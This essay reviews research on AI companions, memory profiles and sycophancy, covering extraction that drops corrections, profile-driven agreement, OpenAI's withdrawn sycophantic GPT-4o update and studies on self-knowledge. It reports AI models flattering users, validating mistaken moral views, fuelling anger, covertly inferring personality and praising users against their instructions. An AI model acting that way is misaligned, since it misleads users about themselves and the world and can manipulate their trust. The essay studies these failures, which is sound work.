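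Tests of commercial memory systems support this account of extraction. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) generated short conversations in which a simulated user held a mistaken view, passed them through three such systems, and then asked a model a related question. They attribute much of the sycophancy to extraction, which tended to keep snippets of what the user had said and lose the assistant's corrections. With one system, Mem0, the model adopted the user's mistaken moral view about as often when the assistant had challenged it (42.1% of cases) as when the assistant had supported it (43.7%), counting only questions the model answered correctly without memory. The figure fell to 6.9% when the simulated user took the view back.

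Ruth would therefore probably do more to correct the note by saying "I was being unfair to her" than the companion would by raising doubts. However, Zep, another of the three systems, did seem to retain some of the assistant's objections.

The main products now write such notes without being asked. When OpenAI introduced memory in April 2024, ChatGPT mostly saved details after a strong cue, such as being told to remember a trip. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a background process has also drawn on users' past chats since April 2025, and in June 2026 the company began rolling out a more capable version that combines many conversations into one regularly updated summary. Users can read the summary, but it leaves out some of what ChatGPT can draw on, which may include files and connected email.

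OpenAI designed the new system to keep facts current. After a trip, for example, a note that someone is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that they went. This works well for travel because a trip has an end date, but the system has no date for when Ruth stopped being angry. The summary may change if she later writes warmly about her sister, but nothing prompts a revision if she stops mentioning her.

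Other products work similarly. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, extracts details after each chat and keeps them in a running summary, a feature the company extended to all users in March 2026 (Glennon, *Claude Has a Memory. Here's How to Use It*). Replika describes its memory as having layers, some of which users can see in a tab while others draw on patterns from the whole conversation history. It usually stores the friends and relatives a user mentions, according to Replika's *Profile Information*. Character.AI added tools in May 2026 that let users fix key details and shape what a character knows about them and the story (Kim, 2026, *Character.AI Expands Memory Tools Amid Legal Scrutiny*).

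### Traits the user never mentioned

A model can also respond to things about Ruth that she never stated. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 people in the US each exchange fifteen messages with a GPT-4 chatbot. The model then estimated each person's scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from the transcript. The researchers measured the correlation between these estimates and people's answers to a standard questionnaire. A correlation is 0 when two sets of scores are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly.

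The result depended on the chatbot's instructions. The average correlation was 0.44 when the chatbot was told to assess the user's personality covertly, 0.22 when it was told only to get to know the user, and 0.12 when it acted as an ordinary assistant. The estimates therefore account for roughly 20%, 5% and 1% of the variation between people (the squares of the correlations). Participants found the covert assessment about as natural and pleasant as the friendly chat, so a user might not notice the difference.

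*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Coifman, 2025) reports a less successful test, in which several models were given 555 interviews where people had talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The best correlation between the models' personality estimates and people's questionnaire scores was only 0.27. The models had to work from whatever the interviewer had asked, whereas the chatbot in the earlier study could steer towards revealing subjects. Coifman's questionnaire also had only ten items, against sixty in the earlier study, and shorter questionnaires give noisier scores that are harder to match. The two studies suggest that a companion which asks personal questions can form a rough but unreliable picture of its user within about twenty minutes.

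Both studies counted an estimate as accurate if it matched what people believed about themselves. If a man wrongly thinks he is easy-going, a model that calls him easy-going counts as accurate. High accuracy would therefore mean that the model was good at inferring how people see themselves, which it needs to do to mirror their self-image.

Models can sometimes guess a user's opinions as well as their personality traits. After the two weeks of conversation in Jain and colleagues' study, the students judged how well two models had inferred their political views. Of these students, 71% rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate, and 45% said the same of Claude Sonnet 4's. Some students may have made their politics obvious, so the models may not always have relied on indirect clues. A guess can affect a single reply without being stored, or the system can save it in the memory profile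 alongside things the user actually said.

### Characters that users write

The creator of a Character.AI character writes a description of it and can add sample dialogue. The person chatting can also write a persona, which describes who they are in the story. The software keeps these texts and uses them as context for the replies. For example, if a user creates a loyal best friend who can't stand the user's sister, the character will probably take the user's side against her.

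For *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied 22,374 discussions posted on Character.AI's main Reddit forum between October 2022 and March 2025. Three researchers developed categories by hand from a sample, and a language model then applied them to the rest. Ma, Niu and colleagues describe users as both performers, who play a version of themselves or someone quite different, and directors, who shape the character that responds.

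One user who was already questioning his gender tried out he/him pronouns with the characters, and said that this helped him realise he was trans. He learned something new from his own reaction to hearing the pronouns, though the characters' use of them was no evidence about his gender, since he had told them which to use. Another user reported that whenever she mentioned gaining weight, the characters told her that her curves were beautiful. That may have been comforting, but she can't learn much about how she looks to other people from a reply that never varies.

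Users continue to direct the companion after the chat has begun by editing, deleting or rating its replies, or by swiping to get a new one. An edit replaces the companion's words in the transcript with the user's, and the model then continues from them as if it had written them. The next reply tends to move towards the edit, and the changed transcript is enough to explain this, although some forum members believed that editing trains the character.

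Swiping for a new reply can produce agreement even from a model that usually disagrees. Suppose a character sides with Ruth in three replies out of ten, and she swipes until it does or until she has seen five replies. She has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting a reply that agrees with her. The transcript then continues from the reply she chose, so the character seems to have agreed with her from the start.

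Users don't fully control their companions. One user specified a character shorter than themselves, at 5 feet 3 inches, but it still "towered over" them, probably because romantic fiction often describes men that way. Others complained that a character reflected its creator's opinions. A companion's replies can also hurt. One user set up a story about a cheating partner and began to cry when the character said that they had not been enough for him. They attributed their reaction to low self-esteem. The user had chosen a scene that touched an existing fear, and the model produced a line that fitted the scene.

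People who post on a forum about Character.AI are probably more involved than most users. The automated coding was also less reliable for emotions (0.49 agreement with the researchers, where 1 is perfect) than for identity (0.73).

### A model fine-tuned on one person

Fine-tuning comes closest to the common belief about companions. The developer continues training an existing model on a smaller set of text, in this case one person's messages. This changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones, so the model tends to write like that person. It can pick up their opinions as well as their phrasing, since the messages contain both. Michelle Huang's diary chatbot probably did not work this way.

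For *Artificial Intimacy* (2025), Mirabelle Jones and three colleagues fine-tuned chatbots on individual people's social media data. Jain and colleagues report that many participants called the chatbots creepy, invasive and uncanny, and that the researchers wrote of a "mimicry of emotional connection". In a later doctoral thesis, Jones presented this work as part of a method that uses participatory art to explore how people feel about new technology. The study is therefore good evidence that close imitation can disturb people, but it can't show how most users would react to a product they had chosen and grown used to.

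People write social media posts for an audience, so a chatbot trained on those posts will imitate the self they show in public. Ruth may have posted only birthday greetings to her sister, in which case the fine-tuned model would express more affection for her sister than Ruth felt that night.

Fine-tuning is harder to undo than a memory profile. If a note about Ruth's sister is wrong, someone can find and delete it, but what a model learns in training is spread across many weights, so there is no single entry to remove. Companies can also use similar personal data without fine-tuning. Jain and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini can take a user's search history into its context, and that Meta's AI app tailors replies using activity on Facebook and Instagram.

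### Agreement with everyone

Preference training can lead a companion to side with Ruth even if it has no information about her beyond the message she has just typed. The developer uses many people's ratings to train a model that all users share. If raters like replies that take their side, the model learns to take the side of whoever is typing. Ruth's sister could open the same app, complain that Ruth had made a scene over forty minutes, and be told that she was right too.

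In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT with this fault and withdrew it within days, as it describes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

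OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and likely to please users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A hypothetical example shows how giving user ratings more weight can favour flattery without anyone deciding to reward it. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user ratings for 20%, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. If the split changes to 60% and 40%, the flattering reply wins by 0.72 to 0.68.

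Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated evaluations looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response, which it later called the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The trial users' approval was also short-term feedback, so it was unlikely to reveal the problem.

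This account comes from OpenAI, which was responsible for the episode and had reasons to present it as an honest mistake. Its admission that it overrode its own testers is more convincing because it is embarrassing. Its explanation of the cause is less certain. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model handled memory and newer data, so the ratings may not be the only cause. OpenAI also said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect.

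## How much more does an AI agree with a user it knows?

Preference training can make a model agree with any user, even a stranger. Researchers measure how much knowing the user adds to this by giving a model the same question with and without information about the person asking, then comparing the answers.

More agreement is sometimes warranted. If Ruth says it was inconsiderate of her sister to arrive forty minutes late for dinner, a companion can reasonably agree. If she says her sister never respects her, it has reason to doubt that, since the same sister drove her to hospital in the spring. A test that counted all agreement would treat agreeing with either claim as the same fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only unwarranted agreement, where a model validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should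 have corrected, qualified or resisted. Other researchers use an outside standard, such as a crowd's verdict on a dispute or the answer key to an exam question.

### Advice to people who were in the wrong

Jain and colleagues, whose 38 students used a chatbot for two weeks, tested for agreement using ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide who was at fault. In all ten, readers had blamed the poster. ChatGPT rewrote each post as a dilemma that any student might have, ending in a question such as "Was I wrong?", and five models answered it. In one dilemma, a guest had brought animal products to a plant-based meal. GPT-4o judged whether each answer suggested that the user had done anything wrong. If it didn't, the answer counted as agreement sycophancy. This test is lenient because an answer could take the user's side almost entirely and still pass by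 mentioning one small fault.

With no information about the user, the models found no fault in 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 73% (GPT 4.1 Mini) of answers. The researchers then added a memory profile of up to twenty sentences, which a model had written from one student's chats. They report that agreement sycophancy rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini.

These figures are percentage points, because they are coefficients from a linear regression on an outcome coded as 0 or 1. Gemini therefore went from 30% to about 75%, Claude from 36% to about 69%, and GPT 4.1 Mini from 73% to about 89%. The end points are approximate because the regression also adjusts for the student's gender and politics and for how well the model had understood their personality. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

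It is less clear that knowledge of the user caused the increase. The students' full chats, from which the profiles came, raised agreement sycophancy by only 12 points for Gemini, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude. Conversations that contained nothing about the student raised it by 9 points for Gemini and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini. How accurately the model had understood the student's personality made no significant difference either. Llama 4 Scout showed the reverse pattern, with a 25-point rise from the full chats and no significant change from the profile.

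The instructions may explain much of the gap between profiles and chats. When the researchers supplied a profile, they also told the model to use the student's personality traits in its answer. They gave no such instruction with the full chats. The 45 points therefore measure the combined effect of the profile and the instruction to personalise. Commercial products may also combine the two, but Jain and colleagues could not test those products' memory features directly.

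The Reddit verdicts are also less reliable once ChatGPT has rewritten the posts. In one example from the study's survey, the user asks whether it was wrong to suggest a hairnet to a friend whose long hair keeps ending up in the meals she cooks. Many sensible people would say it wasn't. If the rewriting removed details that made some posters blameworthy, the starting rates overstate sycophancy. The increases are harder to dismiss, because the dispute is the same with and without the profile, and a student's personality has little bearing on who was at fault.

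### Seeing an issue from the user's side

To measure perspective sycophancy, Jain and colleagues asked GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The students read pairs of explanations, one written with the student's chats in the model's context and one without, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each matched their political views.

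Having the chats in the context made no significant difference by itself. Ratings rose only when the model had worked out the student's politics. They were about 0.4 higher for Claude and 0.24 higher for GPT 4.1 Mini when the model inferred those politics very accurately than when it could infer nothing. Some of this difference may come from students who rate everything highly, because the students also rated the model's accuracy and the regression doesn't adjust for such raters. A close match isn't necessarily excessive. For example, suggesting paper ballots to someone who already favours them does no harm if the explanation is fair.

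A second study shows more directly that a profile can determine which side a model takes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with user profiles drawn from Reddit posts or generated by a model. When they reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the replies switched sides. These profiles stated the preference outright, so the models did not have to infer it.

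Profiles also narrowed the advice models gave. Without a profile, GPT-5.4's replies covered 87% of the options that would have been useful to a particular user, and with a profile they covered 34%. Users may find this harder to notice than open flattery. Someone who asks how to meet people and gets four suggestions that suit a shy person can't tell that the model would have offered a stranger other suggestions.

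### Advisers challenge and peers give way

Emotional support and agreement can change separately. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models with and without a persona, a short description of an invented user. GPT-4o wrote the personas from randomly chosen traits such as age, education and personality, and Kelley and Riedl didn't tell the models what to do with them. Another model then compared the two replies to each question, so a result of 50% means the persona made no difference.

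On 250 requests for personal advice, the reply written with a persona was more emotionally validating in 65.8% of comparisons and more hedged in 70.0%, but more accepting of the user's framing in only 26.8%. For instance, if someone asked how to make a partner reply to messages faster, a reply could challenge the framing by questioning whether slow messages were the real problem. Emotional validation rose on average, but two of the nine models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed no significant change on these requests.

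Kelley and Riedl used disputes from the same Reddit forum as Jain and colleagues. Personas again made the replies more validating, but they had no consistent effect on how the models assigned blame (50.3%). This seems to conflict with the large increases Jain and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and scoring, but a plausible reason for Kelley and Riedl's milder result is that they did not instruct the models to personalise their replies.

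The result was the opposite in debates. A model first argued for an assigned position, such as that biofuel is a sustainable way to cut carbon emissions, and then a simulated user said they strongly disagreed. The reply written with a persona was more open to the user's position in 72.6% of comparisons. In a check on one model, Qwen3 235B, a few demographic details produced the effect, but a neutral text did not.

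The researchers then had two copies of Qwen3 235B argue for ten rounds, one defending its position and the other playing the user. Giving the defender a persona did not make it abandon its position significantly more often. The defender did abandon its position more often when the simulated user argued from supposed personal experience, and when it had to defend the user's long-term goal, such as avoiding injury, against an immediate preference, such as a taste for extreme workouts.

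Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal details strengthen whatever role the model is playing. A model acting as an adviser uses them to question the user's account, while one acting as a peer uses them to find common ground. Apps like Replika cast the model as a friend or partner, so a companion may give way where an assistant with the same information would object. Users also tell companions a great deal about their lives, so they can easily argue from personal experience. For example, a user who wants to stay up until three could say that early nights have felt lonely since her divorce, which may persuade the model more than a general argument about sleep.

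However, Kelley and Riedl did not put the same question to the same model both as an adviser and as a friend. The advice and debate tests also differed in subject, format and judging criteria, so the role may not explain the difference in results. Giving way in a debate isn't a fault if the other side has the better argument, and a model can challenge a user's framing without having any insight into that user. The researchers also attached personas to questions at random, so a reply that traced someone's problem to their anxious temperament relied on a trait that had nothing to do with the person who wrote the question.

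### Counting only unwarranted agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with one of 953 invented people. They labelled the claim in each message beforehand, for example as false, contested or impossible to check. A grader model rated each reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then used the rating and the label to classify any agreement as warranted or unwarranted. The grader matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 92% of 299 examples.

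Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching person directly before the message raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

The profile had to fit the message to raise the rate of agreement much. A profile of somebody else changed the rate little, and a matching profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the message, leaving the rate 2.4 to 3.5 points above the starting level. A long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, whereas Jain and colleagues found that irrelevant text made some models more agreeable.

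Without any profile in the context, a long conversation with one of the invented people still raised unwarranted agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even if the conversation was with a different person from the one in the message. This suggests that personal conversation makes models somewhat more agreeable in general, which is relevant to companions because much of their context consists of it.

Without any personalisation, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed very open to it. This 20-point gap is almost three times the average effect of giving the model a user profile. People who least want to be corrected may therefore be the least likely to be corrected, even by a model that knows nothing else about them.

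### Do raters reward agreement?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested the usual explanation of sycophancy, that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, in three large collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one in all three. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from Anthropic, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (where members of the public vote on pairs of replies) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (which samples people in five countries). In each collection, though, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

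These results weaken the usual explanation, but they don't rule it out. In Chatbot Arena, the difference reached 23.4 points when the user had made a false claim about a moral or personal matter, which is the kind of claim people bring to a companion. In Community Alignment, it was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim, so the result depends heavily on who is rating and what they think they are judging. A small preference could also grow during training, but the researchers did not test this by training a model on the data.

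Training can also encourage unwarranted agreement when a model rates the replies. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy and supportiveness. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate" the user's views and marked down replies that challenged the user. The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model to satisfy instructions for 20 such qualities. On average, these copies agreed wrongly 39.9% of the time, against 36.9% for copies trained on instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. The researchers had picked the 20 qualities because they seemed likely to increase wrongful agreement; randomly chosen qualities increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. Still, a companion's developer has an obvious reason to reward supportiveness, and might train for agreement without meaning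 to.

Models may also agree with users because they adopt claims that appear in their context, which has little to do with approval. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models also adopt claims from sources other than the user. When an apparently reliable source contradicts the user in the same prompt, models side with the source more often. This would be a particular problem for companions, because their context rarely includes anyone's account but the user's.

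### When a remark becomes a memory

If models tend to adopt what is in their context, what a memory system puts there matters a great deal. Bensal and colleagues traced lost corrections to extraction. They also compared the effects of extracted memories and the raw chat by counting how often a model switched from a correct answer to the simulated user's wrong one.

On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched its answer in 5.7% of cases when it had the whole earlier conversation. When it instead had memories extracted from that conversation, it switched in 41.2% of cases with Mem0, 34.3% with MemOS and 18.1% with Zep. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The differences were much smaller on science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% with the whole conversation to at most 3.7% with extracted memories. A model that has learned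 a chemical fact thoroughly may keep to it whatever the user believes, but it may treat a note about the user's moral outlook as guidance on how to answer.

Lost corrections are only part of the problem, because calling something a memory also seems to give it extra weight. When the researchers supplied the raw chat under the heading and instructions normally used for memories, the switching rate on moral questions rose from 12.6% to 21.4%. Earlier chats and memories also strengthen the user's influence when the user is right. In a version where the simulated user was right and the model had at first been wrong, they led the model to the correct moral answer in 72% to 87% of cases.

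Xiang and colleagues found that giving a model the full conversation, even without a memory system, made it more likely to follow a user's misleading history. They tested seven memory systems with two models on questions of fact, after a conversation in which the user had revealed a mistaken belief or a misleading preference. Qwen3-8B gave the answer that the user's history suggested 27% of the time with no memory, 45% with the full conversation, and between 44% and 65% with the memory systems. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 19%, 33%, and 32% to 43%. Most of the memory systems did worse than the full conversation.

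In another of their tests, extraction sometimes helped. The conversation contained both the user's preference and evidence against it, such as a favourite laptop and the better specifications of a rival. Qwen3-8B followed the preference in 99% of cases with the full conversation and 69% with Mem0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed it in 40% of cases with the full conversation, far fewer with some memory systems, and 98% with SuperMemory. Much depends on whether the system extracts the evidence and retrieves it with the preference, because otherwise the model has nothing to weigh against the preference.

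*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. It gave each of 18 models about ten notes on a user, followed by a question that called for an objective answer, and found a median failure rate of 97.8%. Failures were about as common when the question invited the model to confirm the user's self-image (94.9%) as when the notes recorded an opinion (92.4%).

The 98% figure comes from combinations of notes and questions that the researchers found with a search program because they reliably made models fail. The researchers also drew three replies to each question and counted a failure if any of them was bad. If each reply had an independent 50% chance of being bad, 87.5% of the questions (1 − 0.5³) would count as failures. The benchmark is good at exposing a weakness, but it can't show how often users encounter it, so the 98% is not the share of ordinary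 replies that are sycophantic.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

GPT-5.2's failure rate with stored notes about the user varied widely between tests. In Bensal and colleagues' tests using Mem0, the model failed on 3.5% of science questions and 41.2% of moral questions. It failed on 59% of the *PersistBench* questions, which was the lowest failure rate of any model tested there.

What counts as sycophancy also varies. Wang and colleagues scored resistance to it on a 100-point scale, and the average fell by 61.7 points when models had both a profile and retrieved memories. But their judge compared each personalised reply with a general one and marked it down for drifting towards the user's preferences, so some reasonable tailoring may have lowered the score. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' figure of 6.97 points is much smaller and excludes warranted agreement. It averages models that almost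 never agreed wrongly with models that did so nearly half the time.

Most of these figures depend on AI judges. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. Random mistakes would tend to hide a real increase, but the mistakes may not be random. Kelley and Riedl found that personal details make replies more hedged, and a judge that misses gently worded criticism would wrongly count those replies as sycophantic. Bensal and colleagues avoided this problem by using multiple-choice questions.

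Newer models are not consistently safer. GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly in Jain and colleagues' study, and Claude 4.6 Opus barely changed in Bhattacharjee and colleagues'. But the equally recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's mistaken moral view in 40% of cases with Mem0, and GPT-5.4's resistance score in Wang and colleagues' study fell from 76 to 10 when it had a profile. The size of the effect in the models that leading companies released in autumn 2026 is unknown, because none of these studies covers them.

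The use of simulated users also limits these findings. Their profiles are complete, while real memory profiles are patchy. In several of the tests, researchers chose or wrote the question to lead the model into error, but most questions real users ask have nothing to do with their profiles. Only Jain and colleagues used conversations from real people, and those people were students who used a general chatbot largely for coursework and practical questions. Someone who has confided in the same companion for three years has given it far more to agree with, and none of these researchers tested a model on such a history.

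## Does talking to a companion give people self-knowledge?

Self-knowledge means having true beliefs about one's own feelings, motives, habits and values. Some people hope AI will help them gain it. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people*, 13.7% of interviewed Claude users most wanted personal transformation from AI. This category includes self-understanding, but also behaviour change, therapeutic support and companionship.

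People can feel that they know themselves better when they don't, and they can also gain self-knowledge without feeling that they have. Murphy, the Quartz journalist, felt that he knew himself less well after his months with Replika, but he may still have learned something true about himself.

### Telling insight from the feeling of insight

Suppose Ruth talks to her companion about her family every night for a month and concludes that she is a patient person. She would feel just as sure if the companion had flattered her into believing it, so her own report can't show whether she is right. Asking the companion doesn't help either, because most of its information about her came from her. A researcher needs outside evidence, such as her friends' opinions, records of what she has done, or how well she predicts her own behaviour.

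A study could test whether talking to a companion improves self-knowledge by asking two hundred people to make ten predictions each about their next fortnight, such as whether they will phone a parent, lose their temper at work or go running as planned. They would also say how confident they were. Half would then talk to a companion for a month while the other half kept a diary, and everyone would make ten new predictions and rate their confidence again. If both groups got 60% right both times, but the companion users' confidence rose from 65% to 80%, they would have gained only a feeling of self-knowledge. If their accuracy rose to 70% while the diary writers' stayed at 60%, talking to the companion would probably have taught them something about themselves.

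A correct prediction doesn't always show self-knowledge, though. A woman whose companion keeps calling her disciplined may go running to live up to the description. That might be good for her, but she would have changed herself without learning what she was already like. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about the past. For example, they can compare someone's estimate of how often they cancelled on friends last year with old messages, which later conversations can't alter.

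Many beliefs about oneself can be checked, but researchers have rarely checked them. Most studies of AI reflection tools are short and small and have no comparison group, as Nepal, Soh and colleagues point out in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026). Some questions about oneself can't be settled by any record of behaviour, such as whether a man loves his partner or is only afraid of being alone.

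### Plenty of praise and little challenge

In *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), Muriel Leuenberger, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, starts from the fact that other people shape how we see ourselves. Someone whose jokes get laughs, for example, may come to think she is funny. Leuenberger asks how AI companions affect self-conceptions, the pictures of themselves that people use to make sense of their lives, plan ahead and relate to others. Accuracy is only part of what makes such a picture good. A person can see themselves accurately and still suffer because others look down on a relationship that matters to them.

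In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger compares talking to a companion with keeping a diary, because the conversation is entirely about the user. People can tell a companion things they would be embarrassed to tell a friend, or that a friend would find shocking or repetitive. This may reveal inconsistencies and self-deception. Leuenberger adds that a companion's agreeable manner can make people more confident, and that they can safely try out ways of being that they would hide from others.

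The field study *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) gives some support to the claim about disclosure. People using an AI health tool shared much more than they would have told a person, because they did not expect it to judge them. But the tool wasn't a conversational companion. Users wrote a reflection and got one personalised reply, and they described the process as journaling with feedback. So people may not need a relationship with an AI to be frank with it, and what they frankly say about themselves may still be wrong.

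Nepal and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on what happens in such conversations. They analysed transcripts from a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either with a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering nearly identical questions in a plain form. They ran the trial first with students and then with a larger US sample matched to the census. The figures here come from the second round, in which 122 people talked with the chatbot.

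A language model, checked against human coders, marked each message in which a participant drew a conclusion about themselves from experience. It marked about 14.6% of messages on the first day, when participants discussed their interests, values and skills, but only 2.8% when they were planning their next steps. This fits Leuenberger's claim that such conversations can prompt introspection, but suggests that how much they do so depends largely on the questions. The coding is fairly rough, and it counts false conclusions as well as true ones.

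After talking at length with a chatbot during a four-day careers programme, 106 participants were asked how the study had changed the way they thought about themselves. About two thirds described no change, and one wrote that "it's just reaffirmed things I already knew". The programme was short, and its focus on careers may not reach much of a person's character. Still, most participants didn't report even feeling that they had learned something new.

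The chatbot's behaviour supports Leuenberger's main worry, that companions give feedback that is too positive or leave out feedback a person needs. Its instructions were to avoid being overly agreeable and to ask gently challenging questions, but it praised participants in 51.7% of its messages and challenged them in only 1.2%. More than half of the participants were never challenged. The rate of praise stayed between 48% and 57% whether people were exploring options, describing a bad day, revising a plan or typing a few words, and rose to 67% only after they committed to something.

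People can't learn much about themselves from praise they receive whatever they say. If a teacher wrote "excellent" on every essay, a pupil could enjoy the comment without learning which essays were good. However, Nepal and colleagues found no sign that the praise did harm. Participants who received almost three times as much as others did no worse on any outcome. None of those outcomes measured whether people saw themselves accurately, so the finding is evidence against the idea that flattery made them feel worse, but little evidence about whether it misled them.

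Participants who talked to the chatbot ended up slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful than those who filled in the form. The differences were under a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary). The programme was meant to help people commit, but a student who becomes less sure because she realises she chose medicine only to please her father has still learned something about herself.

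Nepal and colleagues think it more likely that pressure from the chatbot caused the doubt. The chatbot kept asking people to choose a goal or a strategy, and when they hesitated it almost always asked again. Those it pressed most often reported the most doubt at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for how doubtful they had been at the start. The commitments people made after a second request were also the weakest. These findings don't prove that pressure caused the doubt, because undecided people would hesitate more and so be asked more often. If it did, some of the doubt was a reaction to the chatbot, and participants could learn little about their careers from it.

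Leuenberger's other objections are harder to test. She argues that a companion is poorly placed to correct self-deception because it can't observe its user's behaviour or discuss the user with anyone else. It may also fail to object when a user is cruel to it, which may lead the user to think such behaviour is tolerable. The transcripts of career conversations contain little evidence about cruelty, but they do show that a model may stay agreeable even when instructed to do the opposite.

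She also thinks that companions lack relational depth. Commitment, vulnerability and getting through hard times together help make a relationship worth having, and they shape the people in it. Someone who nurses a friend through an illness may learn that they are reliable. A companion never needs nursing, so it can't give its user that chance. The argument is strongest for people who would otherwise spend the time with friends. It is weaker for someone who is housebound and has no visitors, although even they might practise less empathy if they got used to a partner that needs none.

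Finally, a company can change or shut down a companion at any time. Luka upset many Replika users with updates that altered their companions' personalities, and Character.AI's bankruptcy has since put all its characters up for sale. Suppose a man has come to think of himself as witty because his companion laughs at his jokes. If an update makes it more reserved, he may mistake the change in the software for a change in himself and conclude that he has become dull.

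### A model built from a person's own records

Giubilini and four co-authors (2024) make a more hopeful case in *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*. They propose using a language model as a moral adviser, personalised with a person's writing and other information about them. It would infer the person's values from past and present records and state them explicitly, including values that had changed over the years. Earlier proposals for AI moral advisers either built in a fixed set of values or relied on users to know their own. Giubilini and colleagues want the model to help users identify their values, which users find difficult. They acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the technology can do this.

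A companion that can read a user's email and calendar, as one version of Replika could, might correct the user's selective memory. But patterns in those records can be hard to interpret. If someone who puts family first has skipped many family dinners for work, they may value work more than they admit, or they may have been working overtime to support their parents. The messages alone might fit both explanations, so a companion that confidently chose one could use accurate evidence to convince the user of something false.

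In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested something close to this proposal. Twenty people from varied cultures and occupations texted an AI companion for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. Each then spent two hours reviewing what the AI had inferred about them. It mapped the topics they had discussed, with the evidence for each, and answered questions as it predicted they would. It also filled in the Portrait Values Questionnaire on their behalf, using a 57-item version that covers 19 values with three items each, and explained its answers.

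By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values. The AI's questionnaire answers matched their own only moderately, and it consistently overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Participants liked having a "third-person mirror" and seeing connections they had not noticed. They objected when the AI gave too much weight to things they had mentioned in passing, missed cultural nuances or relied on stock characters.

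In one example, the AI was answering as a participant who had complained about politics and about being bored at work on election day. It wrongly inferred that this person had not voted, though many people who complain about politics do vote. In an ordinary conversation, a companion's mistake like this might never be corrected, and a wrong guess about something vaguer, such as whether its user resents her mother, would be even harder to correct.

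The 13 people's belief doesn't show that the AI was accurate, because cold reading can produce the same conviction. Researchers could test this by showing participants several descriptions, including some written about other people, and asking which was theirs. The AI's moderate match with the questionnaire is stronger evidence, but it compares the AI's description with what participants believed about themselves, as did the studies of inferred personality. Giubilini and colleagues' adviser would be most useful where those beliefs are wrong, and in those cases a perfect match would be a failure because it would repeat the error. When the AI and a participant disagreed about tradition, the AI could have been right, but the disagreements consistently ran in the same direction, which suggests a bias in the model more than twenty separate discoveries.

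Yun and colleagues worry most about what happens once an AI has convinced people that it understands them. They warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone's values to mislead or manipulate them. They also found that people may rely too heavily on the AI's explanations. Both risks grow with the user's trust, so if an AI becomes convincing faster than it becomes accurate, it could leave people worse informed about themselves than an AI they doubted would.

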